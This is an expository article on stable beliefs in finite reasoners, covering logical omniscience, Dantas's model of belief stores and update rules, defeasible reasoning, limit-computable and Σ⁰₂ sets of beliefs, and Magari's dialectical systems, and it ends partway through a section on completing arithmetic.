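# Stable beliefs in finite reasoners

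## What is a finite reasoner, and in what ways can its beliefs be stable?

A finite reasoner has limited memory and sensory input, and can take only finitely many steps of inference in any finite stretch of time. Every human is a finite reasoner, and so is any computer program that draws conclusions from stored sentences. Such a reasoner may drop today's conclusion tomorrow because it has thought further, learned something or forgotten something. Epistemologists and logicians have therefore asked which of its beliefs would survive which of these changes. The philosopher Danilo Fraga Dantas, in *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief*, calls a belief stable, roughly, if the reasoner would at some point hold it and never drop it again, supposing it could reason forever. He takes the idea from John Pollock, a philosopher who also built a reasoning program. There are related ideas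 in learning theory, probability theory and psychology. The idea is needed because finite reasoners differ from the believers that the standard theories describe.

### Believers who miss nothing

Two models dominate formal work on rational belief. Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 model uses possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. A believer believes whatever is true in every world they have not ruled out. The Bayesian model uses a probability function to assign each proposition a credence, or degree of belief, from 0 to 1.

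Both models make every believer logically omniscient, meaning that it believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true in every open world. Each world is complete and consistent, so B is also true in every open world, and the believer already believes B. This holds however long the shortest proof of B is. Tautologies, the sentences that are true by logic alone, hold in all worlds, so every believer believes all of them. Probability functions have the same result, because the axioms give every tautology probability 1 and, where A entails B, forbid a lower credence in B than in A. A Bayesian believer can therefore be unsure whether it will rain, but not whether a formula is a tautology, however complicated the formula is.

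No finite reasoner can believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs, if believing something means having it stored. Those consequences include infinitely many tautologies ("if p then p", "if p then, if p then p", and so on). Dantas gives two reasons why a finite reasoner can't store them all. Each stored belief takes up some memory, and the memory is finite. Each also takes at least some inferential work, and the reasoner can do only finitely much of it in a finite time. Christopher Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, adds that most of the consequences are so long that nobody could state even one of them in a lifetime. He calls the human situation the "finitary predicament", and he thinks a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would be in it too.

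Hintikka knew that people fall short of his model, but he defended it as a standard. If a man says that he knows p but not whether q, and someone shows him that q follows from p, it would be irrational for him to keep saying so. Cherniak replies that it would be irrational to try to meet this standard. P implies p-and-p, p-and-p-and-p, and endless other useless sentences, and a person who sat deducing them would neglect inferences on which his survival might depend. The two views are more compatible than Cherniak's tone suggests, because Hintikka's example involves an inference the man has been shown, while Cherniak is talking about inferences that nobody has yet made. One can agree that it is irrational to reject a consequence after being shown it and still deny that there is anything wrong with never having looked for it.

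Philosophers also use the word "ideal" in two senses, as Dantas (2016) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Almost Ideal*. Some mean a reasoner without limits on memory or processing, and others mean one that believes all the consequences of its beliefs and never contradicts itself. A reasoner that is ideal in the first sense can be a terrible guide for finite reasoners like us. If it can check guesses, it can solve any problem by guessing at random until a guess passes, because a billion guesses take it no time. From here on, "ideal reasoner" means one that is ideal in both senses.

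### What a full consistency check would cost

Omniscience seems out of reach for a finite reasoner, because it would require infinitely many beliefs. A more modest ideal is that a reasoner's beliefs not contradict one another. In the simplest logic, that of "and", "or", "not" and "if", this can be tested mechanically with a table that lists every combination of true and false for the atomic propositions in the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if they all come out true on at least one line. With n atomic propositions the table has 2ⁿ lines, so each new proposition doubles the work.

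Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) estimates how many lines of a truth table an ideal computer could check. The imagined machine checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, which may be the fastest physics allows. If it had been running since the big bang, which Cherniak put at 20 billion years ago (more than current estimates), it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, more than 3 × 10⁴¹, so the machine would not have finished it. People have opinions about far more than 138 independent matters.

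This result is often misstated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, for example, credits Cherniak's 1986 book with the point that 140 logically independent beliefs give about 1.4 tredecillion "pairs" to check. But 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could check in about a month. The number 1.4 tredecillion, or 1.4 × 10⁴², is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of combinations of truth values. The difference matters because a set of beliefs can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. Any two of the beliefs "p", "if p then q" and "not q" can be true together, but all three cannot. The entry also calls the beliefs independent, when it should say this of the atomic propositions. If every combination of truth and falsity were possible for the 140 beliefs themselves, there would be nothing to check, because they could not conflict.

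The calculation uses truth tables, which are the crudest method available, and practical programs often settle much larger problems by skipping most of the lines. Still, no known method avoids this kind of explosive growth in the worst cases. The problem is harder for beliefs containing "all" and "some". Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence and every set of premises, whether the sentence follows from the premises. The usual models of rationality therefore require an ability that no algorithm could supply, and Cherniak reports with some surprise that he could find no earlier discussion of the point.

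### A store of sentences and a rule for changing it

An exact account of how a finite reasoner's beliefs change requires a model that allows for imperfect reasoning. Hintikka's model does not, because every believer in it is logically omniscient by construction. Dantas therefore describes a reasoner by what it does with sentences and leaves open whether it reasons well.

His model has four parts: a language, which fixes what the reasoner can think; an input, which is a set of sentences representing what it perceives; a belief store, called KB (for "knowledge base", though its sentences need not be true); and an update rule, written π. The rule takes the input, the current store and a whole number, and returns a new store. The same premises allow many different inferences, and the number determines which one the reasoner makes. The dissertation gives an example of an instruction π might contain: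 if a sentence is in the input and its negation is not in the store, add the sentence to the store. Other instructions may delete sentences.

A reasoner of this type is finite when an algorithm could list the sentences of its language, when its input and its store each contain finitely many sentences, and when an algorithm could carry out π. The store must be finite at every moment, but it can grow without limit, and the definition sets no minimum speed. Cherniak's finitary predicament is stricter because it sets fixed limits on both capacity and time. He says that people, unlike Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), lack a potentially infinite memory. So what is true of every finite reasoner in Dantas's sense as it reasons forever need not be true of a person.

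The model gives a sharp meaning to several things that "believes" can mean in ordinary speech. Suppose a reasoner's store contains three sentences, the first two of which come from an example of Cherniak's:

- It is raining.
- If it rains, the dam will break.
- If the dam breaks, the valley will flood.

Suppose also that π can only take a stored "if A then B" and a stored A, and add B. The three sentences on the list are the reasoner's explicit beliefs, because they are in the store. Its implicit beliefs are all the logical consequences of those sentences, whether or not it will ever draw them. They include "the dam will break", "the valley will flood", "if the dam does not break, it is not raining" and every tautology in the language. Its accessible beliefs are the sentences that a single available inference would produce from the current store. "The dam will break" is accessible. "The valley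 will flood" is not accessible yet, because "the dam will break" must be in the store first, but it would be if π could combine several steps into a single inference. "If the dam does not break, it is not raining" will never become accessible, because the reasoner has no rule that could produce it.

The traditional defence of omniscience is that real people implicitly believe all the consequences of their beliefs. Dantas objects that this makes omniscience too easy to attain. A reasoner that has no stored beliefs and cannot infer anything would still implicitly believe every tautology, and so would count as perfectly logical. Implicit belief depends only on the reasoner's stored beliefs and the logic the theorist chooses, whereas accessible belief depends on the reasoner's ability to reason.

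### How a belief comes loose

In the dam example, the store only grows, because each new sentence follows from the old ones and no later deduction would make the reasoner withdraw it. In much everyday reasoning, a later deduction can make the reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion. Imagine a traveller whose store contains these sentences: the timetable lists a train at 9:15; today is 1 May; 1 May is a public holiday; the timetable does not apply on public holidays. She follows a sensible rule of thumb, that a train on the timetable will run unless she has found a reason to think otherwise. She first concludes that the 9:15 will run. A few steps later she connects the date with the holiday, sees that the timetable does not apply today, and withdraws the conclusion.

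Her first step was a defeasible inference, one whose conclusion the reasoner may have to withdraw after learning or working out more. Classical logic doesn't allow such inferences, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In a nonmonotonic logic it can, so a reasoner that follows one needs rules for deleting sentences as well as for adding them. The traveller's case also shows why accessible belief is a poor guide to what will last. "The 9:15 will run" was accessible to her at the start, but she gave it up after ten seconds' thought.

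Three things can unsettle a belief. The first is further reasoning from the same evidence, which is what happened to the traveller, since no news reached her in those ten seconds. Further reasoning can also unsettle a belief without defeasible inference, as when a reasoner finds a mistake in an earlier calculation or discovers that its starting beliefs contradict one another. The second is new evidence, such as a notice on the platform announcing a strike. The third is loss of memory. The traveller may forget when the train leaves, or she may remember the time but forget where she got it, so that she keeps the belief but has nothing to support it.

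In *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016) build a logic in which perceiving, inferring and forgetting are separate operations on a reasoner's explicit beliefs. Perceiving and inferring can only add beliefs, so only forgetting removes them. A reasoner that believes the light is on and then perceives that it is off ends up with both beliefs. Representing the traveller's change of mind would require letting inference delete beliefs, which Dantas's update rule allows.

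Human forgetting is also messier than deleting a sentence from a list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Macrae and MacLeod (1999) in which people received 20 "facts" about a fictional island. One group then practised 10 of them, and later remembered those 10 better, and the other 10 worse, than a group that had not practised at all. It seems that going over some beliefs can make a person forget others. The encyclopedia also describes Frederic Bartlett's 1932 study, in which British readers repeatedly retold a Canadian folk tale and over time turned its canoes into boats. A model that can only keep or delete sentences does not directly capture this kind of change, in which a memory remains but its content changes.

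An ideal reasoner would change its beliefs only in response to new evidence. It has already drawn every conclusion its present evidence supports and taken account of every consideration that would defeat a tempting one, so further thought would change nothing. It also forgets nothing. But it could not learn about the strike by logic alone. This may be part of why formal theories of belief change deal with evidence at length but barely deal with further thought or forgetting. Cherniak (1983) complained that idealising memory away had been "virtually universal in philosophy", and his first example was W. V. Quine's influential picture of the human belief system.

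A finite reasoner's belief can be safe from one of the three dangers while exposed to another. Someone who has correctly added up a long column of figures is unlikely to change their mind about the total through further reasoning, but may soon forget it. A juror with an excellent memory may have thought the case through to the end and still change her mind when a new witness appears. Dantas's notion of stable belief concerns only the first danger, the effect of the reasoner's own further thinking. It assumes that the evidence stays fixed and that nothing leaves the store unless the update rule removes it.

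## When is a belief stable if the reasoning could go on for ever?

Whether a belief is stable depends on the series of stores that a reasoner would pass through if it kept reasoning. The reasoner starts with the store KB0. Its update rule π applies inference 1 to KB0 to give KB1, then inference 2 to KB1 to give KB2, and so on without end. Dantas calls this series the reasoning sequence. The inferences are numbered in the order in which the reasoner would prefer to draw them. A sentence φ is a stable belief if there is a stage i such that φ is in KBj for every j from i onwards.

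In *Ideal Reasoners Don't Believe in Zombies*, Dantas (2017) cites Pollock's 1995 definition of warrant, under which a belief is warranted if, after some stage of the reasoning, it always remains undefeated. Dantas's version depends only on whether the sentence is in the store, so it applies to any reasoner, including one that reasons badly.

### The formula and an example

Dantas writes KBω for the set of a reasoner's stable beliefs and defines it like this:

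KBω = ⋃ᵢ ⋂ⱼ≥ᵢ KBⱼ

The formula is easiest to understand from right to left. For a given stage i, the intersection of KBi with all the later stores contains only the sentences present in every one of them. The union then pools these intersections for all possible i. The right-hand side is therefore the set of sentences that, for at least one stage i, are in the store at i and at every later stage.

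Suppose the traveller who hoped to catch the 9:15 is also wondering about the weather. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines two reliable people, Jones and Smith, one of whom reports that it is raining and the other that it is not. Suppose the traveller has heard both reports and has a bad habit of switching, each time she thinks about the weather, to the report she disbelieved the time before. The first eight stages of her reasoning might go as follows.

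| Sentence | KB0 | KB1 | KB2 | KB3 | KB4 | KB5 | KB6 | KB7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timetable does not apply today | – | – | – | in | in | in | in | in |
| The 9:15 will run | – | in | in | in | – | – | – | – |
| It is raining | – | in | – | in | – | in | – | in |

Suppose too that each row continues as it has begun. "The timetable does not apply today" is a stable belief, because it is in every store from KB3 onwards. "The 9:15 will run" is not, because it leaves the store at stage 4 and never returns. "It is raining" is not stable either, because after any stage there is a later even-numbered stage at which it is missing, so none of the intersections contains it. If the union and intersection symbols were swapped, putting the intersection on the outside, the formula would give the sentences that are in the store at infinitely many stages, including "it is raining".

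A stable belief may have come and gone several times before it settles. In another of Pollock's examples, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. He then considers that Herbert, an ornithologist, says some are not, and he gives up the conclusion. Next he considers that Simon, whom he trusts, says Herbert is incompetent, and this restores his first argument. If no further reasoning makes him give up the belief again, it is stable.

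### What the stable beliefs should be

If a reasoner's update rule does nothing, the reasoner keeps all its initial beliefs, so they are stable however unreasonable they are. Stability is therefore not enough for rationality, and a standard must also specify which beliefs the reasoner should end up with. Dantas does this with the strictly ideal reasoner, which believes all and only the logical consequences of its evidence and does not believe everything. Its evidence is its input together with its initial store.

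Dantas added the word "only". The ideal reasoner Robert Binkley described in 1968, logically omniscient and free of contradiction, could also believe for no reason that the number of stars is even. The requirement that an ideal reasoner not believe everything excludes one that credulously accepts every sentence in its language. It also means that, in classical logic, no reasoner with contradictory evidence can be strictly ideal, because a contradiction entails every sentence.

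Dantas reaches the same notion by asking what a reasoner ought to believe. In the usual logic of obligation, an act is obligatory if it happens in all ideal worlds and permissible if it happens in at least one. He replaces the worlds with Binkley's ideal reasoners. A reasoner ought to believe what all the ideal reasoners with its evidence believe, and it may believe what at least one of them believes. Their baseless beliefs differ, so they all share only the consequences of the evidence. A maximally rational reasoner believes exactly what it ought to, which makes it strictly ideal. A minimally rational reasoner falls short of that but believes only what is permissible, and an irrational reasoner believes something that is not.

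This account has a gap because it applies to each belief separately. One ideal reasoner might happen to believe that the number of stars is even, and another that it is odd. A reasoner that believed both but never combined them would still count as minimally rational, because each belief is permitted on its own. Dantas takes minimally rational reasoners to be free of such conflicts, but his definition does not guarantee it. The gap does not affect the maximum, which is what he needs for stable belief.

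A standard like this is useful for finite reasoners only if we can't know in advance that they all meet it or all fail it. Dantas therefore requires that some possible finite reasoners be maximally rational, some minimally rational and some irrational. Whether they are depends on what "believes" means in the definition. If it means explicit belief, no finite reasoner can be maximally rational, since none can store all the tautologies. If it means implicit belief, the main condition becomes "the store entails φ if and only if the store entails φ". Every reasoner with a consistent store satisfies that, so none is merely minimally rational. Accessible belief does better than either, at least in classical logic, as Dantas shows by describing a reasoner that meets the standard.

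### A finite store and infinitely many stable beliefs

The classical reasoner starts with an empty store. It has a complete set of axioms and rules for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". The axioms are patterns such as "x = x", each with infinitely many instances. A typical rule adds B when the store contains A and "if A then B". The reasoner also has fixed lists of all the terms and sentences in its language. Inference number i has i rounds. In round j, the reasoner writes down every instance of an axiom that uses only the first j items on its lists, then applies every rule to the sentences it already has.

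Each round takes a finite amount of work, since there are finitely many patterns, rules and items to put into them. Working in rounds matters because if the reasoner tried to finish all the instances of "x = x" before starting on the next axiom, it would never get to the next axiom. Every proof has finitely many lines and uses finitely many instances, so some round produces its last line. Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that every logical truth of first-order logic has a proof, so every logical truth eventually enters the store. Nothing else enters, because the rules derive only logical truths from logical truths.

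This reasoner deletes nothing, so whatever enters its store stays there. Its stable beliefs are all the logical truths, which are infinite in number, although its store is finite at every stage. This is consistent because KBω is not one of the stages. Someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever will reach every whole number but will never have counted them all. Likewise, the classical reasoner never has every logical truth in its store at once. Dantas (2017), in *No rationality through brute-force*, concludes that a finite reasoner can only approach maximum rationality as its reasoning sequence goes on, so he thinks efficient reasoning matters to epistemology.

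The classical reasoner is maximally rational for both accessible and stable belief. If it lacked an axiom that its other axioms can't replace, it would be only minimally rational, and if its store contained a contradiction, it would be irrational. All three classes therefore include finite reasoners, as Dantas requires.

The reasoner's success with accessible belief depends partly on how much Dantas includes in each inference. Inference number i includes all the rounds up to i, so a proof of a million lines counts as a single available inference. If each number instead stood for one application of one rule, as in the example of the dam and the valley, only the axioms would be accessible from an empty store. Stable belief depends much less on the size of each inference, since all the logical truths would still be stable beliefs provided that the reasoner took its small steps in an order that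 left none of them out.

### Why accessible belief is not enough

A classical reasoner never has to take anything back. The traveller does, so Dantas also wants a standard for reasoners that follow a nonmonotonic logic. He considers logics in which every classical consequence of a store is still a consequence, and so is every sentence in the store. He also requires that adding a store's own consequences to it should neither produce new consequences nor remove old ones. (The four properties are known as supraclassicality, reflexivity, cut and cautious monotony.)

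Together these properties make accessible belief a demanding standard. The accessible beliefs of a strictly ideal reasoner have to be right from the start, and further reasoning from the same evidence can never change them. The traveller does not qualify, because her first conclusion about the 9:15 is not a consequence of everything she knows. To qualify, she would have had to make sure beforehand that nothing else she knew would defeat it.

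Dantas argues in his dissertation that no finite reasoner can do this in general. Suppose that ψ follows from a store but would no longer follow if φ were added to it. Then φ does not follow from the store, because adding something that already follows never removes a conclusion. Every nonmonotonic logic has infinitely many such cases, since one can attach a different tautology to the same case each time. For a strictly ideal reasoner, ψ is accessible from the smaller store but not from the larger one. Dantas infers that the reasoner can compute both facts in finitely many steps, and so can compute that φ does not follow from the smaller store. If it could do that for every φ, it could decide which sentences fail to follow in classical logic, which Church's theorem shows no algorithm can do.

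The argument goes wrong where Dantas assumes that the reasoner can compute both facts. The reasoner can establish that ψ is accessible by trying inference 1, then inference 2, and so on until ψ turns up. But no number of failures establishes that ψ is not accessible, because it might turn up at the next attempt. A finite reasoner must complete each inference in finitely many steps, but it need not be able to survey all of its inferences together. Dantas's classical reasoner is a counterexample to the assumption, because it is finite and its accessible beliefs are exactly the logical truths. If finite reasoners could always compute which sentences are not accessible, this one could decide classical logic, which is impossible.

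Covering infinitely many cases also doesn't mean covering all of them. Dantas remarks that nothing restricts which stores and sentences are involved, so in the limit they could be all of them. But a method can recognise infinitely many unprovable sentences and still be useless for the rest. For example, anyone can see that "p", "q", "r" and so on are not logical truths, and this doesn't make first-order logic decidable.

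The conclusion is too general as well. In a note to his paper on zombies, Dantas states that a logic with the four properties is not recursively enumerable, meaning that no algorithm can list its consequences. A small logic about a dog, which is not his example, is a counterexample. If a store entails "Rex is a dog", and everything in the store follows from "Rex is a dog and Rex barks", the store's consequences are whatever follows classically from "Rex is a dog and Rex barks". Otherwise, they are only the store's classical consequences. "Rex barks" therefore follows from "Rex is a dog" alone. It no longer follows if "Rex is old" is added to the store, because "Rex is old" does not follow from "Rex is a dog and Rex barks".

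This logic is absurdly cautious, but it is nonmonotonic and has all four properties. A reasoner that follows it needs only to find proofs that the store entails "Rex is a dog" and that "Rex is a dog and Rex barks" entails each stored sentence. If these proofs exist, a finite search will find them. Meanwhile, the reasoner can derive the store's classical consequences, which are also consequences in this logic whether or not the special condition holds. So an algorithm can list all the consequences, and a finite reasoner can have exactly the right accessible beliefs. Accessible belief runs into trouble with rules that permit a conclusion on condition that no proof of something exists.

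### Adopting first and withdrawing later

A simpler argument, again not Dantas's, shows how such rules cause trouble. We can list all the sentences of first-order logic as A1, A2, A3 and so on, and for each An add to the language a new sentence, Bn, that occurs nowhere in the original list. The reasoner's rule for every n is "believe Bn unless An is provable", so Bn is a consequence of the rules exactly when An has no proof. These rules resemble the default rules that Ray Reiter introduced in 1980, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, permit certain conclusions so long as they are consistent with what one knows.

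Suppose that some finite reasoner had exactly the right sentences Bn among its accessible beliefs. One could then decide whether any given An is provable by running two searches in parallel. The first goes through the reasoner's inferences in turn, looking for Bn, and the second goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of An. If An is provable, the second search eventually succeeds, and if it isn't, the first does. The procedure would therefore always give an answer, and provability in first-order logic would be decidable. Church showed that it isn't, so no finite reasoner has the right accessible beliefs about these sentences.

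A finite reasoner can nevertheless have the right stable beliefs about them. Suppose it adopts Bn at stage n without checking anything, and spends part of every stage searching for proofs. If it finds a proof of An, it deletes Bn and never restores it. When An is unprovable, the search never finds a proof, so Bn stays in the store forever. When An is provable, its shortest proof has a finite length, so the search reaches it at some stage and the reasoner deletes Bn. So Bn is a stable belief exactly when An is unprovable, as the rules require. The reasoner changes its mind about each Bn at most twice, once to adopt it and once to withdraw it.

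Suppose that A1 is "if something is both red and round, then something is red". The reasoner will hold B1 only until it finds the short proof of A1. Now suppose that A2 is "if something is red and something is round, then something is both". A2 has no proof, because it is false in a world containing only a red brick and a round white plate, so B2 is stable. A person can use this counterexample to see that A2 is unprovable, but Church's theorem implies that no algorithm can recognise every unprovable sentence. The reasoner doesn't need to do so, because it only checks whether its finite store contains a proof yet.

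Dantas builds his own nonmonotonic reasoner on this plan. He starts from rules of the form "if γ is believed and φ cannot be inferred, infer ψ", and replaces "φ cannot be inferred" with "φ is not currently in the store". The reasoner adds ψ at once, then checks at every later stage whether φ has appeared. If it has, the reasoner deletes ψ and everything it derived from ψ. Dantas thinks this method will work for nonmonotonic logics generally, although how far it extends is a further question.

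Dantas's paper on zombies contains a sound argument of the same type as the one about An and Bn. It concerns a principle that the philosopher David Chalmers uses to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The principle is that whatever ideal reflection cannot rule out is possible. Dantas considers a logic that includes this principle, so that "possibly φ" is a theorem exactly when "not φ" is not. Anyone who could list the theorems of this logic could also list its non-theorems, and so could decide what is a theorem. Deciding this is impossible because the logic includes classical logic, so the theorems cannot be listed. A finite reasoner can instead believe "possibly φ" until it proves "not φ". Dantas concludes that its belief at any particular stage is only a defeasible reason to think φ possible, because it may still prove "not φ" later.

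### The same rules in a different order

A reasoner's accessible beliefs include everything that any of its inferences would leave in the store, regardless of which inference it would make first, while its stable beliefs depend on the order. Dantas gives the example of a reasoner with φ in its store, whose inference 1 deletes φ and adds another sentence, and whose other inferences do nothing. If the added sentence is "not φ", then φ is accessible because inference 2 would leave it in the store, and "not φ" is accessible by inference 1. Judged by its accessible beliefs, the reasoner contradicts itself and is irrational. In its actual reasoning sequence, however, φ disappears at stage 1 and never comes back, so only "not φ" is stable. If φ was itself a contradiction, the reasoner has merely replaced a contradiction with a logical truth. Dantas sees nothing irrational in this and counts it in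 favour of stable belief.

He is right about the example, but dependence on order is not always so harmless. Under one of Dantas's sample instructions, a reasoner adds a sentence from its input whenever the negation is not already in its store. Its input might contain both "it is raining", from Jones, and "it is not raining", from Smith. If it deals with Jones's report first, "it is raining" enters the store and keeps Smith's report out forever. If it deals with Smith's first, the opposite happens. Two reasoners with the same evidence and the same rule can therefore end up with contradictory stable beliefs, which neither would revise however long it reasoned.

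This also makes it harder to say which of a person's beliefs are stable. People have no fixed order in which they would draw all their inferences, and what someone thinks of next may depend on a chance remark. Dantas mentions that a reasoning sequence can also be understood as a plan for how to reason, with the numbers standing for times. On that reading, a person without such a plan may have no definite set of stable beliefs. A stricter definition would count only beliefs that would be stable in every order that neglects no inference, but Dantas does not require this.

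Better rules can remove some of the dependence. When two arguments defeat each other and nothing else favours either, Pollock treats both as defeated, which he calls collective defeat. Someone who has heard both Jones and Smith should therefore have no belief about the rain. A reasoner that follows this policy, and withdraws the first report when it considers the second, reaches the same position whichever report it starts with.

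The policy matters more in Pollock's version of Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. A fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. For each ticket, there is an equally good defeasible argument that it will lose. Suppose a reasoner goes through the tickets in order and accepts each of these conclusions unless its stored beliefs already rule it out. After 999,999 tickets, it can deduce that the last ticket will win. It will hold that belief forever, though it favours that ticket only because it considered it last. Under Pollock's policy, the million arguments defeat one another, so the reasoner does not conclude that any particular ticket will lose, though it may still believe that each is very unlikely to win.

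## Which sets of beliefs can a finite reasoner settle on?

A finite reasoner can settle on more sets of beliefs if it can retract conclusions than if it can only add them. For example, no algorithm can list exactly the sentences Bn for which An has no proof, but a finite reasoner that can retract conclusions can have exactly those Bn among its stable beliefs. Logicians worked out the limit of this extra power in the 1960s, and some quite ordinary sets of truths lie beyond it.

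### Procedures that may change their answer

An ordinary decision procedure answers yes or no and then stops. In *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, Hilary Putnam (1965) asked what happens if the procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. He pictured a machine that receives a number and prints a finite series of yeses and noes, the last of which is correct. Nothing marks the last answer as final, so someone watching the machine can't be sure that no other answer is coming. The idea is probably a few years older than the 1965 paper, since Putnam's 1961 report for New York University has almost the same title.

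A property P of numbers is a trial-and-error predicate if there is a computable function f, with values 0 and 1, such that for every number x:

- if x has P, then f(x, n) = 1 for all large enough n;
- if x lacks P, then f(x, n) = 0 for all large enough n.

How large n must be can vary with x, and there may be no algorithm for computing it. E. Mark Gold's limiting recursion, also from 1965, extends the idea from yes-or-no questions to functions with whole-number values. A function g is limiting recursive if some computable f(x, n) equals g(x) for all large enough n. Both notions are now usually called "limit-computable".

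Pollock put the idea to work in epistemology. In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter about his reasoning program OSCAR, he describes what may be the greatest problem for designers of defeasible reasoners: in general, no algorithm can list the conclusions that a set of premises and rules warrants. David Israel and Raymond Reiter noticed this in 1980, and Pollock gave a more formal proof in 1992. A defeasible reasoner therefore can't work like a theorem prover, which adds conclusions and never has to withdraw one. Pollock asks it to meet two conditions instead, for every proposition p that it is interested in:

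- If p is warranted, then at some stage p becomes justified and stays justified from then on.
- If p is not warranted, then at some stage p becomes unjustified and stays unjustified from then on.

Here p is "justified" if it has an undefeated argument among those the reasoner has built so far, and "warranted" if it has one among all possible arguments. Pollock calls the resulting series of conclusions a defeasible enumeration, and a reasoner that meets the conditions "i.d.e.-adequate".

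Dantas lists Putnam's, Gold's and Pollock's notions as relatives of stable belief, but all three are stricter than his. His definition places no condition on sentences that are not stable, so it allows the traveller's "it is raining" to keep entering and leaving her store without end. Pollock's condition on unwarranted propositions rules this out.

A reasoner settles a sentence if, from some stage onwards, the sentence is always in the store or always out of it. If a reasoner settles every sentence, its set of stable beliefs is limit-computable, because we can set f(φ, n) to 1 when φ is in KBn and 0 when it is not. The converse also holds, because given a suitable f, a reasoner can store at stage n those of the first n sentences φ for which f(φ, n) = 1.

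Limit-computability is a slightly weaker condition for credences than for yes-or-no beliefs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) calls a probability function limit-computable if an effective procedure, given any sentence, outputs a sequence that converges to the sentence's probability. The outputs can keep changing forever by smaller and smaller amounts, whereas a sequence of 0s and 1s must eventually stop changing if it converges.

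### Where stable belief runs out

A computer program halts on an input if its run on that input eventually ends. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will halt. The table lists four sets of programs and, for each set, the best that a finite reasoner can do with sentences of the form "this program is in the set".

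| Programs that... | Kind of set | What a finite reasoner can do |
|---|---|---|
| halt on input 1 | enumerable | add the sentence when the run ends, and never withdraw it |
| run for ever on input 1 | limit-computable (Δ⁰₂) | add the sentence at once, and withdraw it for good if the run ends |
| run for ever on at least one input | Σ⁰₂ | keep the sentence from some stage on if it is true, but perhaps never settle it if it is false |
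| halt on every input | not Σ⁰₂ | no method gives the right stable beliefs |

A reasoner can store the sentence "P runs for ever on some input" and run the program P on input 1, then input 2, and so on, starting each run when the previous one halts. Each time a run halts, it drops the sentence for one stage and then restores it. If P does run for ever on some input, the reasoner never gets past the first such input and never drops the sentence again, so the sentence is stable. If P halts on every input, the reasoner keeps dropping and restoring the sentence for ever.

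A set is Σ⁰₂ (sigma-nought-two) if something belongs to it exactly when there is an a such that, for every b, some condition holds that an algorithm can check. A sentence φ is a stable belief exactly when there is a stage i such that φ is in KBj for every later stage j, and an algorithm can check whether φ is in KBj by computing KBj. A finite reasoner's stable beliefs therefore always form a Σ⁰₂ set. Conversely, every Σ⁰₂ set of sentences is the set of stable beliefs of some finite reasoner, because the method for programs works for any condition of this form. The reasoner tries one a at a time, and if some b fails the check, it drops φ for a stage and moves on to the next a. A set is Δ⁰₂ if both it and its complement are Σ⁰₂, and the Δ⁰₂ sets are exactly the limit-computable ones.

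To prove the last row of the table, suppose that some finite reasoner had as stable beliefs exactly the true sentences of the form "program P halts on every input". One could then write a program Q that, given a number k, computes KBk and the stores after it, one by one, and halts when it finds a store that lacks the sentence "Q halts on every input". (A program can refer to its own text in this way by a theorem of Stephen Kleene's.) If the sentence is stable, it is in every store from some stage i onwards. Q then never halts on input i, so the reasoner has a false stable belief. If the sentence is not stable, there is a store without it after every k. Q then halts on every input, so the reasoner is missing a true belief. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such reasoner exists.

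Some unsettled beliefs are therefore unavoidable. Suppose a reasoner had the right stable beliefs of the form "P runs for ever on some input", and also settled every sentence of that form. Another reasoner could then store "P halts on every input" whenever the first one's store lacked the corresponding sentence, and it would be right about every program, including Q. So any reasoner with the right stable beliefs of this form must keep adding and removing some of the false sentences for ever.

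### Magari's dialectical systems

The Italian logician Roberto Magari found a large family of procedures that do settle every sentence. He wanted to model a mathematician, or a whole mathematical community, choosing axioms by trial and error. *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes these procedures, called dialectical systems, which date from the 1970s. A system has a list of sentences to propose as axioms, a way of deducing consequences, and a sentence that serves as the contradiction. Deduction takes time, so at each stage the system has deduced only some of the consequences of its current axioms. Each stage proceeds as follows.

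1. If no contradiction has turned up among the consequences, add the next sentence on the list to the axioms.
2. If one has turned up, find the shortest opening stretch of the current axioms that is enough to produce it. Discard the last axiom in that stretch, and clear away all the axioms after it.
3. Continue from the next place on the list, proposing the later sentences afresh, including any discarded before.

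The provisional theses at a stage are the consequences of the current axioms that have been derived by then. The final theses are the sentences that are provisional theses from some stage onwards. Dantas later used the same condition to define stable belief, so the results about final theses also apply to what a finite reasoner can stably believe.

The list acts as a ranking, because when sentences conflict, the system always drops the one that comes latest in the list. Amidei and colleagues compare this with the AGM theory of belief revision (after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson), in which believers who must give something up choose the sentences that matter least to them. How much a sentence matters in that theory depends on how much it explains and how informative it is, whereas in Magari's systems it depends only on the sentence's place in the list. But Andrews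 and San Mauro point out in *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (2025) that AGM revision treats checking a whole set of beliefs for consistency as a single step, although in general no algorithm can do it. A dialectical system only has to react if a contradiction turns up, and never has to establish that its axioms are consistent.

### Completing arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel showed that if these axioms are true, they neither prove nor refute some sentences of arithmetic. A reasoner on Magari's plan can settle all of these sentences. It treats the axioms as fixed and goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a list, S1, S2, S3 and so on. It keeps each sentence unless it finds that the sentence contradicts the axioms together with the sentences it has kept from earlier in the list. Whenever it discards a sentence, it reconsiders any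 later ones it had discarded.

This procedure can restore a sentence that the reasoner discarded earlier. Suppose S2 contradicts S1, so the reasoner discards S2. It then finds a long proof that S1 contradicts the fixed axioms, so it discards S1 too. The reasoner now has no reason to reject S2, so it takes S2 back.

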